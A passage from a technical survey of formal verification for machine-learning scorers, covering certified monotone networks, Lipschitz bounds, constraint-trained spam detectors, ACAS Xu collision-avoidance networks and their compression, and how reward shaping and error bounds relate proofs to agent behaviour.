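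For a network with one hidden layer, the slope is the sum of one fixed number for each active unit. In this example, the slope is z₁ − 0.4z₂, where each z is 1 if its unit is active and 0 if not. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest slope over the whole input set, and the network passes if that slope is not negative. If the −0.4 were −1.2, the smallest slope would be −0.2 and the network would fail.

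During training, a penalty discourages negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs per step. If the trained network fails the solver's check, the method raises the penalty and trains again. The simplest form of the penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so Liu and colleagues added a small constant to the penalty. The solver can stop once it has proved that the slope is at least zero, which matters because finding the exact minimum becomes impractical at around a thousand units.

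The method certifies deeper networks two layers at a time. If every pair of layers is monotone, so is the network, but a monotone network can contain pairs that are not. The method therefore applies the penalty to each pair, which reintroduces a milder form of the restriction on weights.

The solver's check is necessary because violations can be hard to see. Liu and colleagues trained a network using only a penalty on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Four of its 13 inputs were supposed to raise the score. For one person in the data, the score looked monotone when plotted against each of these four inputs separately, but lowering several of them together raised the score.

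In their 2020 tests, certified networks fitted a family of 27 two-input functions more closely than deep lattice networks or networks with non-negative weights did. The certified networks also had higher test accuracy on real datasets than the best earlier methods.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A designer can also limit how steep a network is by limiting its weights. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so only the weights can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the distance between two inputs is measured as their largest difference in any one coordinate, a layer magnifies that distance by at most the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit. Multiplying these factors across the layers gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If training rescales every layer so that its factor is at most 1, the network has a Lipschitz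 constant of at most 1, whatever its depth.

This bound is often loose. In the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), each layer has a factor of 2, so the bound is 4, but the true constant is 2 because the two units are never active together. A network trained to keep the product of the factors low may therefore be flatter than the designer intended and fit the data less well.

Limiting a scorer's Lipschitz constant gives each decision a safety margin. If the constant is at most K, an applicant who scores m points above the threshold stays approved after any change to her inputs smaller than m/K. Applicants near the threshold have almost no margin. Chen and colleagues mention a method from 2021 that minimises a global Lipschitz constant and lets the classifier abstain on inputs where its answer is not robust.

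### Training against counterexamples

Non-negative weights guarantee only monotonicity, and Lipschitz bounds limit only steepness. Chen and colleagues wanted one training method for many properties, including several at once. Their model is a list of rules, and each rule adds a number to the score when all its conditions hold. For example, their detector for cryptojacking (secretly using website visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency) has a rule that adds −1.99 if the site runs at most one background process and does not use WebAssembly, a format for fast browser code. Any sum of decision trees can be written as such a list, with one rule per leaf.

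Training alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations:

1. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, adds a tree that reduces the errors of the current model. The method converts the tree into rules.
2. An integer-programming solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property. If it finds none, the method returns to step 1 for the next tree.
3. The method turns the pair into a constraint on the numbers that the rules add, then retrains the model for one pass through the data under all the constraints collected so far.
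4. The solver checks the new model, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until every property holds.

Suppose the solver finds that a site with three background processes scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. If the rules that apply to the first site add up to R₂ and those that apply to the second add up to R₁, the new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂. This constraint covers every pair of inputs that triggers the same two sets of rules, so fixing one counterexample can remove many violations. The constraints may eventually contradict each other, and the method then reports failure, but this did not happen in the experiments.

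The researchers used three datasets, containing 4,000 websites, 40,000 Twitter accounts and 422,672 web links posted on Twitter. They chose the properties based on which features an attacker would find cheap or expensive to change. For instance, they found that Twitter accounts with more followers cost more in 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum. They therefore required that extra followers never make an account look more like spam, so an attacker who wants to use this feature to avoid detection has to pay for more followers.

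Besides monotonicity, they trained for stability, high confidence and small neighbourhoods (a limit on how far small changes can move the score). For Twitter accounts, they also trained for redundancy. They sorted the features that are cheap to change into four groups, and required that an attacker who changes features in only one group cannot get an account past the detector if the model originally flagged it as spam with at least 98% confidence.

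The table gives accuracy, followed by the false-positive rate. The first two rows are ordinary XGBoost models, and the others come from the new method.

| Property | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 99.8%, 0.3% | 92.2%, 2.3% | 98.7%, 1.5% |
| Monotonicity (XGBoost) | 99.8%, 0.3% | 91.9%, 2.7% | 98.8%, 1.7% |
| Monotonicity | 99.8%, 0.3% | 89.8%, 3.2% | 96.4%, 3.5% |
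| Stability | 99.8%, 0.3% | 91.8%, 2.1% | 95.0%, 3.3% |
| High confidence | 99.8%, 0.3% | 91.6%, 2.6% | 95.9%, 5.4% |
| Redundancy | – | 91.0%, 3.2% | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 99.8%, 0.3% | 90.5%, 2.5% | 97.1%, 2.8% |
| All of the above | 98.4%, 3.2% | 89.4%, 2.4% | – |

Accuracy can fall by only a few points while false positives rise sharply. The high-confidence property more than tripled the false-positive rate for links, and enforcing all the properties together raised the rate about tenfold for cryptojacking. For spam accounts, the model with all five properties had almost the same false-positive rate as plain XGBoost but caught 81.6% of the spam accounts instead of 87.0%.

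Some of the accuracy loss comes from the training method, not the property. XGBoost has a built-in monotonicity option, which keeps the values on the two sides of each split in the right order. It lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on spam accounts and not at all on links, while the general method lowered it by 2.4 and 2.3 points for the same property. The general method is also slow. Its median training time was 25 minutes for the smallest dataset, 29 hours for the accounts and three days for the links, compared with about a minute for an unconstrained XGBoost model.

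A defender could instead remove the features that attackers can change cheaply. On the links dataset, a tree model without those features caught 79.9% of spam, while the high-confidence model, which uses them, caught 97.6%. Training neural networks against simulated attacks did not guarantee the properties, since the trained networks had counterexamples in every case for links and in most cases for the other two datasets.

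How much a proof guarantees depends on the constants in the specification. For spam accounts, stability allowed any one cheap feature to move the score by up to 8. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a drop of 8 takes an account from 98% likely to be spam to under 2%. For cryptojacking, the constant was 0.1 for each of seven features, so no two sites' scores can differ by more than 0.7. Because the threshold is 0, no score can exceed 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 67%. No site can reach 98%, so any cryptojacking model with this stability property automatically has the high-confidence property.

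### Boosted trees that predict ground failure

Kumar (2026) measured a much larger trade-off in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake liquefies the soil and the ground slides towards a river bank or another open face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and spreading occurred at 42% of them. The models predict spreading from groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open face, ground slope, and peak acceleration in units of gravity (g).

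Kumar wrote four specifications and checked them with the solver Z3 over a box that contains all but two of the sites. He trained boosted trees with and without monotone constraints. He also trained additive models, which sum one curve for each input and one term for each of several pairs of inputs. The last column shows an additive model with monotone constraints on all four inputs.

| Specification | Trees, unconstrained | Trees, monotone | Additive model, fully monotone |
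|---|---|---|---|
| No spreading predicted if groundwater is deeper than 5 m | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Stronger shaking never lowers the score | Violated | Proved | Proved |
| No spreading predicted beyond 2.5 km from an open face with shaking below 0.35 g | Violated | Violated | Proved |
| The same, but only on ground with a slope below 0.1% | Violated | Violated | Proved |
| Test accuracy | 82.5% | 69.3% | 67.2% |

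The constrained trees lost 13.2 percentage points of accuracy. Always predicting "no spreading" would satisfy all four specifications and be right at about 58% of sites, so the constraints removed more than half of the model's advantage over that guess. Across 33 variants, accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 84.2% without the constraints and from 67.2% to 70.5% with them.

Monotone constraints did not guarantee the groundwater specification because they control the direction of an effect, not its level. Deeper groundwater always lowers the fully constrained model's score, but at a depth of 5.003 m, right beside an open face, the predicted probability was still 50.3%. A simple fix would be to cap the score at the threshold wherever a specification rules out spreading. This would guarantee the three threshold specifications. It would also keep the score monotone in shaking, because the cap applies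 either at every level of shaking or only at the lowest levels. Kumar mentions capping as a possible extension but did not test it.

Ordinary checks missed some of the violations. Testing the unconstrained trees at 1.6 billion grid points revealed no violation of the distance specification, but Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds, in a region of the input space narrower than the grid spacing. The same model predicted spreading with 91% confidence at a point where groundwater was 5.65 m deep. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the inputs, ranked groundwater depth as the least important of the four inputs there, so its explanation would have given an engineer no reason to suspect a problem.

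Proving monotonicity in shaking directly requires Z3 to compare two copies of the 100-tree model, which took 480 seconds. Because a sum of monotone trees is monotone, Kumar could instead check each tree separately. All 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total.

If every tree passes its check, the sum is monotone, but the sum can also be monotone when a tree fails. For example, if one tree drops by 0.1 at some level of shaking and another rises by 0.3 at the same level, the first tree fails its check but the sum still rises. This shortcut suits constrained trees because training has already made each one monotone.

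### When the constraint is true of the data

Requiring monotonicity did not reduce XGBoost's performance on spam links, but reduced it by 13 points on ground failure. The difference probably depends on whether the constraint is true of the data. Suppose a lender estimates scores for two income bands from a few past loans each, and the averages are 62 for the lower band and 60 for the higher. A monotone model, whose score can't fall as income rises, can't reproduce these averages. With equal numbers of loans, its best fit is 61 for both bands. If the true values are 60 for the lower band and 62 for the higher, the constraint halves the error in each band. If the true values are 62 and 60, the constraint introduces an error of one point in each band, and more data will not remove it.

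Gupta and colleagues report that their lattice models were about as accurate as a random forest, and that requiring monotonicity did not reduce accuracy in problems where it was a sensible assumption. They also cite simulations with four inputs and 400 training examples in which a monotone network made smaller errors than an unconstrained one.

The benefit should be largest when data are scarce, as they are when a person has to make each comparison by hand. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) studies how to help someone choose a design with several measurable qualities, such as a car's speed and fuel economy. A program shows pairs of tested designs, the person picks the better one, and a scoring model learns the person's preferences and guides the search for new designs. The model is a set of networks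 whose weights are all positive, so it never gives a lower score to a design that is better in every respect. This monotonicity constraint in effect settles many comparisons, so the person doesn't have to make them. The method found better designs than existing methods did, and it performed worse without the constraint.

Ground failure looks like the opposite case, although the physics supports the constraint. Stronger shaking should make spreading more likely when all else is equal, but the four inputs don't account for every other relevant difference between sites. All the data come from one earthquake, in which shaking varied by location, so an unconstrained model could use shaking as a stand-in for soil differences that the inputs omit. If so, part of its extra accuracy would disappear in the next earthquake, and a random split of the Christchurch sites overstates how much the constraint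 reduces accuracy. Testing this would require data from a second earthquake.

### When a vote for an answer lowers its score

The monotonicity discussed so far concerns the inputs of a finished scorer. In preference learning, the same name also refers to a property of how scores depend on the training data: adding a vote for A over B should not lower A's score. Proving one property does not prove the other.

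*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses a small linear model to show that a vote for an answer can lower that answer's score. Each answer has two features, and its score is β₁ times the first plus β₂ times the second. A has the features (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1). With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.8, A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 0.8. A vote for A over B pushes β₁ down, since B has more of the first feature. If retraining lowers β₁ to 0.5, the scores become 0.5, 1 and 0.8. B's lead over A shrinks from 1 to 0.5, as the voter wanted, but A's own score halves and A now ranks below C. This happens even though both coefficients stay positive, so the scorer is monotone in both features before and after the vote.

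An annotator who noticed that preferring an answer could lower its score would have a reason to vote dishonestly or not at all. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in an answer's log-probability as its score. After individual training steps, the preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

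They also prove a weaker guarantee for a broad class of methods that includes DPO and Bradley-Terry reward models. If training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, adding a comparison with a very small weight never reduces the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two scores with respect to the parameters, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The new comparison moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹(g_A − g_B), so the gap between the scores changes in proportion to

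(g_A − g_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (g_A − g_B)

This is never negative, because H is positive definite at a strict minimum. A's own score changes in proportion to g_Aᵀ H⁻¹ (g_A − g_B), which can have either sign. In the linear example the gradients are the features, so if H is the identity matrix, the gap changes by an amount proportional to 1 and A's score by an amount proportional to −1.

The guarantee covers small changes at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training before they reach one. It also doesn't cover some popular loss functions, including IPO. IPO pulls the gap between the two scores towards 1, so a vote for A can shrink A's lead if that lead is already greater than 1.

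Stronger guarantees exist for simpler models. If every answer has its own separate score, a Bradley-Terry model with a standard penalty on large scores is fully monotone, so a vote for A never lowers A's score. But such a model learns nothing about answers that nobody has compared, and gives them all a score of 0. Fageot and colleagues found that linear models can keep this guarantee and still learn about similar answers, if their features meet a condition they call diffusion. A vote for A over B then pushes A's score up and B's score down, and the effects spread to similar answers without ever leaving A with a lower score.

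Categories meet the diffusion condition. For example, a video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. A vote for one video then also raises the predicted scores of others on the same channel, including new ones, and the guarantee still holds. In experiments on synthetic data, these models were more accurate than the version with separate scores, especially when there were few comparisons. The features inside a language model are learned, and nothing in training makes them satisfy the condition.

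## What has the aircraft collision-avoidance score table shown?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it scores five possible instructions and issues the one with the best score. The scores come from a table that engineers computed in advance. Since about 2016, researchers have been compressing this table and trying to prove that the compressed versions are safe. Anyone with access to the original table can check a compressed version against it entry by entry.

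### From a table to 45 networks

The engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each instruction leads to each possible next state with a known probability. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the outcomes, to calculate the expected penalty for every instruction in every state. The table is therefore a Q function in which lower numbers are better.

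The instructions, or advisories, are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). Seven quantities describe a state: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

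*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values of τ, for a total of 89.8 million states, and takes 944 megabytes. The latest versions of one widely used flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

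In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with a compressed version of an early prototype whose table took over 2 gigabytes. The prototype's developers had distilled the table into 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU units, and outputs a score for each advisory.

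### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. The properties vary widely in how much of the system they cover.

Property 1 is that "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the drone. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

Property 3 concerns the order of the scores. If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" does not have the best score, so the system orders a turn. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks. The researchers left out the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60 seconds or more.

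Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The researchers stated it only for the network used when the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and τ = 0. Reluplex proved it in a little over five hours.

Six of the ten properties held on every network tested, but four of those six, including property 5, were tested on only one network each. Property 2, that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory. Property 8 requires the network to continue with "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are well separated vertically and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found a counterexample in the one network tested. The network disagreed with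 the table there, so compression had introduced the error.

### Collisions in spite of the proofs

All ten properties concern the output of one network for one input. In flight, each advisory changes the next state, and a second later the system may switch to a different network. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together as a closed loop.

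The researchers searched backwards from near collisions, which they defined as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have issued the advisory that leads there. They then repeated the step from the earlier states. If a sequence of states goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system starts to operate, then a legitimate start can lead to a near collision. If every sequence ends before reaching that distance, no legitimate start can.

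To keep the number of network runs finite, the researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. A proof therefore covers only a system that does this rounding. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original system without rounding. If the collision did not recur, they repeated the search with finer rounding.

The search assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Although these assumptions favoured the system, the search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that brought it back, so doing nothing would have been safer.

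In another case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean directly behind the drone, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in their networks, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

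Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, although they checked for collisions only once per second of flight. They found a collision in the original system with the drone flying between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

Random simulation would have missed most of the unusual cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, in batches of 1.5 million, the number simulated in earlier evaluations of the system. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions. The fastest drone in any of them flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 882. Another 150 million encounters, with the aircraft starting at different altitudes, produced only about seven near collisions.

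These collisions are consistent with the proofs by Katz and colleagues. Property 3, for example, guarantees that the drone will turn when the intruder is close and straight ahead, but not that it will turn in time or in a useful direction. The collisions also do not show that compression was at fault, because Bak and Tran ran only the networks, and the original table might contain some of the same errors.

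### Verifying small stand-ins

Proving a property of even one network could take minutes or hours, so Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, tried verifying smaller networks instead. For each of 27 ACAS Xu networks, they trained a stand-in with two layers of ten units. They then merged each original with its stand-in into a network that outputs the difference between their scores. Given a bound, ε, on this difference, the original must satisfy property 3 if its stand-in satisfies it with enough margin.

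This worked for 18 of the 27 networks. The other nine remained undecided, so the researchers checked the original networks and found that six satisfied the property and three violated it. Those three were the same networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of property 3. A stand-in alone could not have established these violations, because a failure within the margin may occur only in the stand-in.

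Xiang and Shao's figures suggest that their method saves about 19% of verification time, less than the large reduction they report. Checking all 27 original networks took 2,238 seconds, and checking the stand-ins took 13. The stand-ins left nine cases undecided, including most of the slowest networks, and checking those nine originals took 1,792 seconds. Checking the stand-ins and then the undecided originals would therefore take about 1,805 seconds. The 13 seconds also appear to leave out the time needed to compute ε, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the whole original.

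Another option is to verify the compressed network itself but reuse work from the original network's proof. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for networks compressed by removing units or rounding weights. In the style of conflict-driven clause learning, the method records the smallest impossible combinations of unit states in the original network, then checks whether each is still impossible in the compressed one. Li and Li tested it on ACAS Xu networks, among others, and report substantially shorter verification times.

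### An exact copy of the decisions

Boniol and colleagues avoided approximation by compressing the tables into binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests one bit of the input at a time and stores identical branches only once. For example, if the advisory is the same for every heading when the intruder is far away, the diagram doesn't need to test the heading in that case.

Each state takes 30 bits. The way states are coded as bits and the order of the questions both affect the size of the diagram. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 changes four bits (0111 becomes 1000). The researchers used a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers always differ by one bit, so neighbouring states tend to share branches. For the table with "strong right" as the previous advisory, automatic reordering of the questions reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

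Each finished diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for a table, and returns the table's advisory for every state. On four small onboard computers, a lookup took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, while running a network took 72 to 514 microseconds.

Much of the reduction in size comes from discarding the scores. There are only five advisories, so three bits can record the chosen one. A plain list of the choices for 89.8 million states would take about 34 megabytes, 28 times smaller than the table. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than that list.

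A verifier can prove a property on a diagram without searching through unit states. It builds one diagram for the states that meet the input condition and another for the states with a forbidden advisory, then computes their overlap. If the overlap is empty, the property holds on the whole grid. If not, any state in the overlap is a counterexample. Boniol and colleagues used this method to prove a new property relating two inputs, which is that the advisory is "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder approaches from behind and is no faster than the drone.

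### How well do the networks match the tables?

Boniol and colleagues also compared the tables with five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. The results differ sharply between states where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" and states where it is a turn.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
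| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

An overall average would hide this difference, because "clear of conflict" covers a large part of the table. The networks are least reliable in the states the system was built to handle. However, the right-hand column counts every mismatch equally, so a weak right turn in place of a strong one counts the same as no turn at all.

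The networks were also probably not meant to reproduce these tables, and Boniol and colleagues do not say that they were. Their tables appear to come from ED-275, an aviation standard published in December 2020, while the networks date from 2017 or earlier and compress an early prototype. The five tables total about 4.7 gigabytes and have ten values of τ, whereas Katz and colleagues describe a table of just over 2 gigabytes, and their networks cover nine values. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from changes between versions of the table.

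The choice of states could also have affected the agreement. By the usual numbering, the five networks are the ones for τ = 0, but Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they used only states at τ = 0 in the comparison. Including other values of τ would lower the agreement for reasons unrelated to compression. The figures are good evidence that these networks can't replace the current tables, but they don't reliably measure how much accuracy is lost through compression.

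### Do the published properties fail on the tables?

Boniol and colleagues checked all ten published properties on their diagrams and found that four fail on at least one table. They conclude that several properties proved for the networks do not hold for the system the networks approximate, and ask whether the tables or the properties should be the correct standard. The table below compares their results with those of Katz and colleagues for these four properties and property 8.

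| Property | Networks tested with Reluplex | Result with Reluplex | Previous advisories whose tables fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and slow | All 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2: "clear of conflict" never scores worst in a similar situation | 36 | Proved on 1, failed on 35 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
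| 5: strong right if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 (previous advisory "clear of conflict") | Proved | Weak right, strong right |
| 7: no strong turns if vertical separation is large | 1 (previous advisory "clear of conflict") | No answer | Weak left, weak right |
| 8: "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if vertical separation is large | 1 (previous advisory "weak left") | Failed | None |

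Properties 5 and 7 do not support the conclusion. Katz and colleagues stated them only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies both. The failures are in tables for other previous advisories. Reluplex also had not proved property 7.

Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams do not store. A diagram can show that "clear of conflict" was not the best choice, but not whether it scored above 1,500 or ranked last. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they translated these properties. The two have identical results on all five tables, as they would if both had been translated as "the advisory is clear of conflict". If that is what they checked, the failures show only that the tables sometimes give a turn advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues had already seen this behavior in the networks and considered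 it acceptable.

Property 2 had also failed on nearly every network, so the claim that the tables violate proved properties depends on property 1 alone. The tables contain the scores, so a short program could check this claim by finding the highest score for "clear of conflict" among the relevant states.

The opposite is true of Property 8, which the network violates and the table satisfies. This fits Katz and colleagues' explanation that the network had departed from its table, although the two studies may have used different versions of the table.

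### Safety Nets

A Safety Net keeps a neural network but corrects its known errors. The developer runs the trained network on every state in the table and stores the states where it gives the wrong advisory, with the correct advisory for each. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the state is not there. The combination matches the table at every grid point however poor the network is, but a worse network needs a longer list.

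Christensen and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on two simplified open-source systems. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. It has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 states. VCAS gives vertical advisories, such as "do not climb", and has nine networks, each covering about 4.05 million states. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same full set of states. This is acceptable here because the aim is to memorise a known table, so there are no unseen cases to predict, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

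The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and gave the right advisory for at least 97% of states. The combined systems, including the lists, were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original tables for HCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VCAS. The full ACAS Xu specification has up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified systems, so the savings may not carry over.

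An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu had different proportions, with networks far larger than its lists. Christensen and colleagues report that one design had 122 megabytes of networks, which matched the table in 95.4% of cases, and 162 kilobytes of lists. The other had 218 megabytes of networks, which matched the table in 95.8% of cases, and 39 kilobytes of lists.

The earlier study divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and added any box without a proof to the list. It did this only for τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues covered every value of τ but checked only the grid points.

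A network that matches the table at every grid point can still be wrong between them. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. A network could give the right advisory at 0 and 9 degrees and the wrong one at 4. This can't happen if the system rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point first, because the network then receives only grid points as input. The original tables work this way, and Bak and Tran used the same idea to make their search finite. If the network receives raw measurements, only a proof over continuous regions covers what it will do in flight.

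### Why several intruders require the scores

The diagrams can replace the tables only when there is one intruder. With several, ACAS Xu has to combine the costs of each advisory across all of them. Suppose that it adds the costs, and that two intruders approach from different sides:

| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder A | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Cost for intruder B | 38 | 12 | 10 |
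| Total | 48 | 24 | 50 |

Going straight on is best overall, although it is not the best response to either intruder alone. A diagram would return "left" for A and "right" for B. If going straight on had a cost of 35 for each intruder, the diagrams would return the same pair, but the total for that option would be 70 and turning left would be best. Because the best decision differs between the two cases while the outputs are identical, no rule that uses only those outputs can choose correctly in both.

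Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limit and estimate that storing the minimum costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. They suggest separately handling the large regions where the advisory is always "clear of conflict", which might free enough space for the costs, but they have not tried it.

Safety Nets can have the same problem. Christensen and colleagues got better results by training networks to pick the best advisory than by training them to reproduce all the scores. For smaller VCAS networks, this reduced the share of states in the list by at least a factor of ten. But the outputs of such a network show the strength of preference for each advisory, not its cost, so adding them across intruders would not give the total cost.

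The 45 older networks output a score for every advisory, so a system could add the scores across intruders. This would require more accurate scores than choosing the right advisory for one intruder does. If each score is within ε of the table's, a total over two intruders can be off by 2ε, and the difference between two totals by 4ε. In the example, going straight on leads by 24, so the networks are certain to make the same choice only if every score is within 6 of the table's.

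## When does a proof about the score say something about behaviour?

When a system acts directly on a score, a proof about the score is also a proof about the system's decisions. If a lender approves everyone above 60, a proof that every applicant in a group scores above 60 guarantees their approval. The link is weaker for rewards, because a trained agent picks actions for the total reward they lead to, and very different step-by-step rewards can add up to the same total.

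### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a robot starts with 5 units of battery charge and takes two steps. The reward for each step is the charge at its end, and the second reward counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The robot can drive to a charger, which drains the battery to 1 unit in the first step and refills it to 10 in the second. Or it can park in the sun, which raises the charge to 6 in the first step, before nightfall lowers it to 2 in the second.

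Now the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In this example, Φ is 10 when the charge is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Route | Charge after each step | Original rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 1, then 10 | 1, then 10 | 10 | 10, then 0 | 10 |
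| Sun | 6, then 2 | 6, then 2 | 7.8 | 6, then 2 | 7.8 |

Shaping the reward makes it no longer monotone in charge, because the first step now gives 10 for arriving with 1 unit and only 6 for arriving with 6. But shaping leaves both totals unchanged, so the robot drives to the charger under both the original and the shaped reward.

This works for any potential that is zero in the final states. The potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can change the starting state s₀. Jenner and Gleave note that potential shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies whatever the environment's dynamics, as does multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

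Two monotone rewards can also lead to different behaviour. If the designer caps the original reward at 6, it stays monotone in charge, but the charger is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the robot parks in the sun. A proof of monotonicity therefore doesn't establish which route the robot will take. It doesn't even imply that the robot keeps its charge high, since the best plan under the original reward starts by running the battery down to 1.

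Shaping preserves the best policy, but it can make that policy easier or harder for a training algorithm to find, so agents trained on two equivalent rewards may still behave differently. Jenner and Gleave made rewards readable by searching for the potential that gives the simplest equivalent reward. On a 10 × 10 grid, the search reduced heavily shaped rewards to something close to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Rewards learned from comparisons remained noisy, which suggests that they contained errors that shaping could not explain. A designer whose reward fails a monotonicity proof could run a similar search to see whether an equivalent reward passes.

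### A bound for rewards that are close everywhere

A proof does carry over to behaviour if it shows that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward on every input. Over a whole run, the two totals for any policy can then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). Let V(π) be the true total that a policy π expects and V̂(π) the learned total. If π* is the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the learned one, then

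V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V̂(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ V(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps hold because the two rewards are close, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for the learned reward. The return of π̂ under the true reward is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, prove the same result for every environment that shares the true reward.

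With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100. The loss can reach this bound. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms whose true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step, and the learned reward is 0.50 in both. The robot may settle in the worse room and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

A loss of 2 is small only if the achievable return is much larger than 2. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for reaching a charger a hundred steps away, after which the run ends, and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return for going straight to the charger is about 0.37. If the learned reward wrongly gives 0.01 per step for standing at the starting point, standing there forever returns 1. A robot that maximises the learned reward therefore never reaches the charger, even though that reward is within 0.01 of the true one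 everywhere.

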